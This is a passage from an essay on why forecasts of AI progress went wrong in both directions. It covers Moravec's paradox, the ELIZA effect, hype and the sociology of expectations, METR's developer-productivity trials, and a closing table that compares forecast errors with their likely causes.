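*CogToM* (2026), which tests language models on social reasoning, comes close to the test that Narayanan wanted. It compares the models' accuracy on each kind of task with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. The two figures were similar for most tasks, which is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox predicts. On a few, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time but the models scored only 30% to 80%. The paper presents these exceptions as evidence for the paradox, but they are a minority even among tasks that researchers found interesting enough to include.

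Narayanan instead argues that AI does well in closed domains, where the rules are complete and a system can practise against quick, accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, but nobody can quickly tell a system which of a million legal arguments are good. Company leaders' forecasts fit this pattern, since those about mathematics and code did best. In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was still very much unsolved. The mathematical discoveries that followed don't refute him, since a computer can check a proof, but comparable results in history or medicine would.

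He also warns that Moravec's paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of what machines couldn't do until performance jumped around 2012. The main ideas behind that jump already existed when Moravec published his book, but researchers lacked fast enough chips.

### Reading a mind into fluent text

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what people typed. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it could find the pattern "I am", keep the rest, and ask "How long have you been unhappy?" It had no information about unhappiness. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in it, including his secretary, who had watched him build it and still asked him to leave the room while she used it. The program gave its name to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding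 because its text is fluent.

The ELIZA effect could lead to early forecasts, because someone who believes that a chatbot already understands her may think that little is left to do. For this explanation to hold, humanlike text must make people believe that a chatbot has a mind, and that belief must make them forecast earlier dates.

The belief that chatbots are intelligent or conscious is common. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, which they knew to be a machine. Afterwards, 90% rated it at least somewhat intelligent and 75% rated it conscious. The questions may partly explain these figures, because when people described in their own words what had seemed human, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Most mentioned things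 like the flow of conversation or the speed of replies.

In a second experiment with 2,400 people, some used a chatbot with a human name, emojis, natural delays and a warm manner, and others used a plain one. People rated the first chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but not significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

What people are told about AI can affect them more than how a chatbot talks. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, and the result held up with 604 people nine months later. The video told people that the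 models could be companions, so the study tested the effect of a message more than that of a manner of speaking.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether humanlike language changes people's forecasts. The experiment used articles about AI in two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants said whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. The humanlike wording made no clear difference to either answer, though there was weak evidence that it affected answers about teachers when the articles concerned language models. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and Druga, 2024) similarly found, in a study of 954 people,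 that humanlike descriptions of two fictitious products did not increase trust in them overall.

Low knowledge of AI is the other suspected cause. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across several studies that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, because it seemed magical to them. Yet these people also rated AI as less capable. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, Americans who scored poorly on questions about AI were less likely to expect expert-level systems. Both findings count against the common view that the public gave early dates because it didn't know how AI works.

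Participants in these experiments were not asked when AI would reach human-level intelligence, and each experiment measured the effect of a few minutes' reading or conversation. Years of using chatbots might have effects that the experiments could not detect.

### Headlines and promises

In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy had shown the embryo of a computer, the perceptron, that it expected would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The perceptron was an early neural network. In 2015 the *Guardian* predicted in a headline that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and a year later *Business Insider* predicted ten million self-driving cars on the road by the same date. Mitchell collects these examples. The *Times* attributed the perceptron forecast to the Navy, so at least in that case the newspaper passed on someone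 else's overestimate.

Hou and colleagues ran a small test of whether articles change people's expectations of AI. In one sitting, 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but their answers on whether AI would match and replace human workers hardly changed. The data were about seven times as likely if the articles had no effect on those answers as if they had one.

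Sociologists have a broader theory of promises, the sociology of expectations, which deals with how forecasts affect the present rather than whether they are accurate. Its central claim, from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), is that people turn promises into requirements. Suppose a laboratory says that it could build a talking computer in ten years. A ministry funds the work, and its budget plan now depends on talking computers. The laboratory must report progress towards them, and rival countries start their own programmes for fear of being left behind, which makes it hard for anyone to say that ten years was a guess.

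The Fifth Generation project followed much of this pattern, including the rise of rival programmes in America and Britain. Brown and Michael (2003), who studied transplanting animal organs into humans, add in *A Sociology of Expectations* that failed promises can badly damage a whole field's reputation. They also observe that people tend to rewrite their earlier expectations to match how things turned out. Kazuhiro Fuchi did something like this when he said that the Fifth Generation's main goal was now parallel processing.

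Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies the theory to AGI in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that promises about AGI are so vast and distant that nobody can check them, which keeps investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would. This fits talk of transforming civilisation quite well, but not Amodei's three to six months or Musk's "end of next year", which anyone could check and many people did.

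The theory rests on case studies, which illustrate a mechanism well but don't measure how much promises distort forecasts. Critics of hype seldom mention that it also implies a promise can help make itself true by attracting money. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which examines essays by the heads of AGI companies, notes that promising a technology brings investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to arrive. If investors had believed the researchers' dates instead of the executives', they would presumably have paid for fewer data centres, and the discoveries of 2026 might have come later.

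### Mistaking capability for deployment

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known account of why AI's effects may be slow even if its abilities grow quickly. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society, rather than to a new species with aims of its own. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses much the same stages as Sarma and colleagues, but splits the spread of products into two. First some individuals try them out, for instance by building simple apps, and later people and organisations adapt what they do.

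The later stages can be slow. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and most people still drive themselves. Willison (2026) reports that in a later essay the two men reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability. They chose software engineering as their example because few regulations protect jobs there. Eric Schmidt's forecast that AI would replace most programmers within a year failed in this way.

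*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. This is a sound objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't weaken the warning about dates. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan agreed that he would be wrong about the limits on AI's speed if systems trained on games and simulations became good at open-ended tasks. Amodei thinks this has begun to happen.

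Even people who use AI every day can misjudge what it does for them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
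| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| The programmers' own forecast | 76 |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The programmers worked more slowly with AI and still believed, after finishing, that it had saved them a fifth of their time. This is strong evidence that people can overestimate AI's present usefulness even just after using it. The slowdown itself is no longer good evidence that AI slows programmers down, because in a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original programmers were now 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones 4% faster. The uncertainty range of both estimates included no effect.

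METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the experiment had stopped working properly. Many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part kept some tasks back for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and him 20. The experiment was therefore missing the tasks on which AI helped most. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.)

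Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for quick jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes records from 22,000 programmers, collected by the company Faros AI. Individuals produced more with AI, but code review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than those gains. Programmers can notice the code they finish well before a colleague finds its bugs.

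### Why people expect too little

Forecasters have lately underestimated AI's abilities more often than they have overestimated them. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Scores rose much faster than they expected. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters' predictions were too low again in his contest for 2023, and AI experts' predictions were even lower. In the 2022 tournament the experts came closer. Both groups' predictions were too low each time, so a lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation.

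A common cause is assuming that a fast trend will fade or that a slow one will stay slow. Todd attributed several of his own errors to the first assumption. Many people made the second when the best language models' scores on ARC Prize's original puzzle test rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and they concluded that real progress was years away. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored about 76%.

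Steady improvement can easily look like a sudden jump. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one puzzle in 1,000.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves far more between the first two rows than between the second and fourth, yet the score stays very low over the first interval and rises by about 50 points over the second. Someone watching only the score would see years of failure and then a sudden breakthrough.

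People also mistake the limits of current methods for limits on what machines can do. In 1967 Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for table tennis. Moravec's readers made the same mistake about vision. This reverses the first-step fallacy of treating one success as proof that progress will continue, since the sceptic treats one failure as proof that it will stop.

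Silly mistakes are especially persuasive evidence that AI reasons badly, because a person who fails at easy puzzles is usually bad at hard ones, and people naturally apply that rule to machines. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, reports that the best models failed on famous puzzles after the researchers had made them trivial. An example would be the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but with a boat big enough for all three. The models could solve other problems that needed the same logic, so the familiar wording seems to have misled them. These failures matter to anyone who relies on such a system, but they were a poor measure of how well AI could reason. The following summer, a model proved a conjecture that had been open for fifty years.

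Assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for machines can therefore push forecasts in either direction. It leads people to expect household robots too early, because people fold laundry easily, and AI mathematicians too late, because people find new theorems very hard to prove. The researchers who gave such a late date for a Millennium-type problem may well have reasoned this way, though nobody asked them why they chose it.

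One cause of late predicted dates has been tested in a randomized experiment. AI Impacts randomly chose which researchers first had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their predicted date was 69 years later than the other group's, though the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Few of the proposed causes of early dates have evidence this good.

Past embarrassments may also make people cautious. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, advisers told her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Premature forecasts had made the field look foolish, while no one had yet lost a job for forecasting AI too late. In 2021 she expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, and one of her examples of optimism was a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s.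 If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Legg's prediction will have been about five years too early, and the 2061 forecast that researchers made in 2016 will have been 31 years too late.

### The cases compared

In most of these cases, the size of the error is much better established than its cause. The table includes one forecast that was about right, because an explanation of the errors should also fit accurate forecasts.

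| Who forecast what | Direction and size of the error | Likely causes | Evidence for the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer chess champion within ten years | Too early by 30 years | Small successes taken as first steps | Moderate: they published their reasoning |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Too early by 46 years so far | The same, and underrating physical work | Weak: inferred from his other remarks |
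| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983, on the Fifth Generation: conversing computers in the 1990s | Too early by 20 to 30 years | Promises that won money and became plans; fear of rivals | Moderate: well documented, but only one case |
| American public, 2018: even odds of human-level AI by 2026 | Too early, by an unknown amount | Vague answers meaning "fairly soon"; perhaps the ELIZA effect | Weak: no experiment has asked for dates |
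| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | Too early by nearly a year so far | Financial motives; faith in bigger models | Weak: a motive does not prove a cause |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writing 90% of everyone's code in three to six months | Too early by 15 months so far | Capability mistaken for deployment; his own company taken as typical | Moderate: adoption did lag behind ability |
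| Programmers in METR's trial, 2025: AI will cut their time by 24% | Too optimistic by 43 percentage points | Judging speed by feel | Strong for the error, weak for its cause |
| Schmidt, 2025: world-class AI mathematicians within a year | Right, or up to two months early | He forecast a capability in a field where machines can check answers | Moderate: similar forecasts about code also did fairly well |
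| Superforecasters and experts, 2022: a 2.3% and an 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Too low: it happened | Expecting slow progress to stay slow | Moderate: the same error recurred in other contests |
| AI researchers, 2023: even odds of solving a Millennium-type problem by about 2050 | Too late by about 24 years | What is hard for people assumed to be hard for machines | Weak: nobody recorded their reasons |
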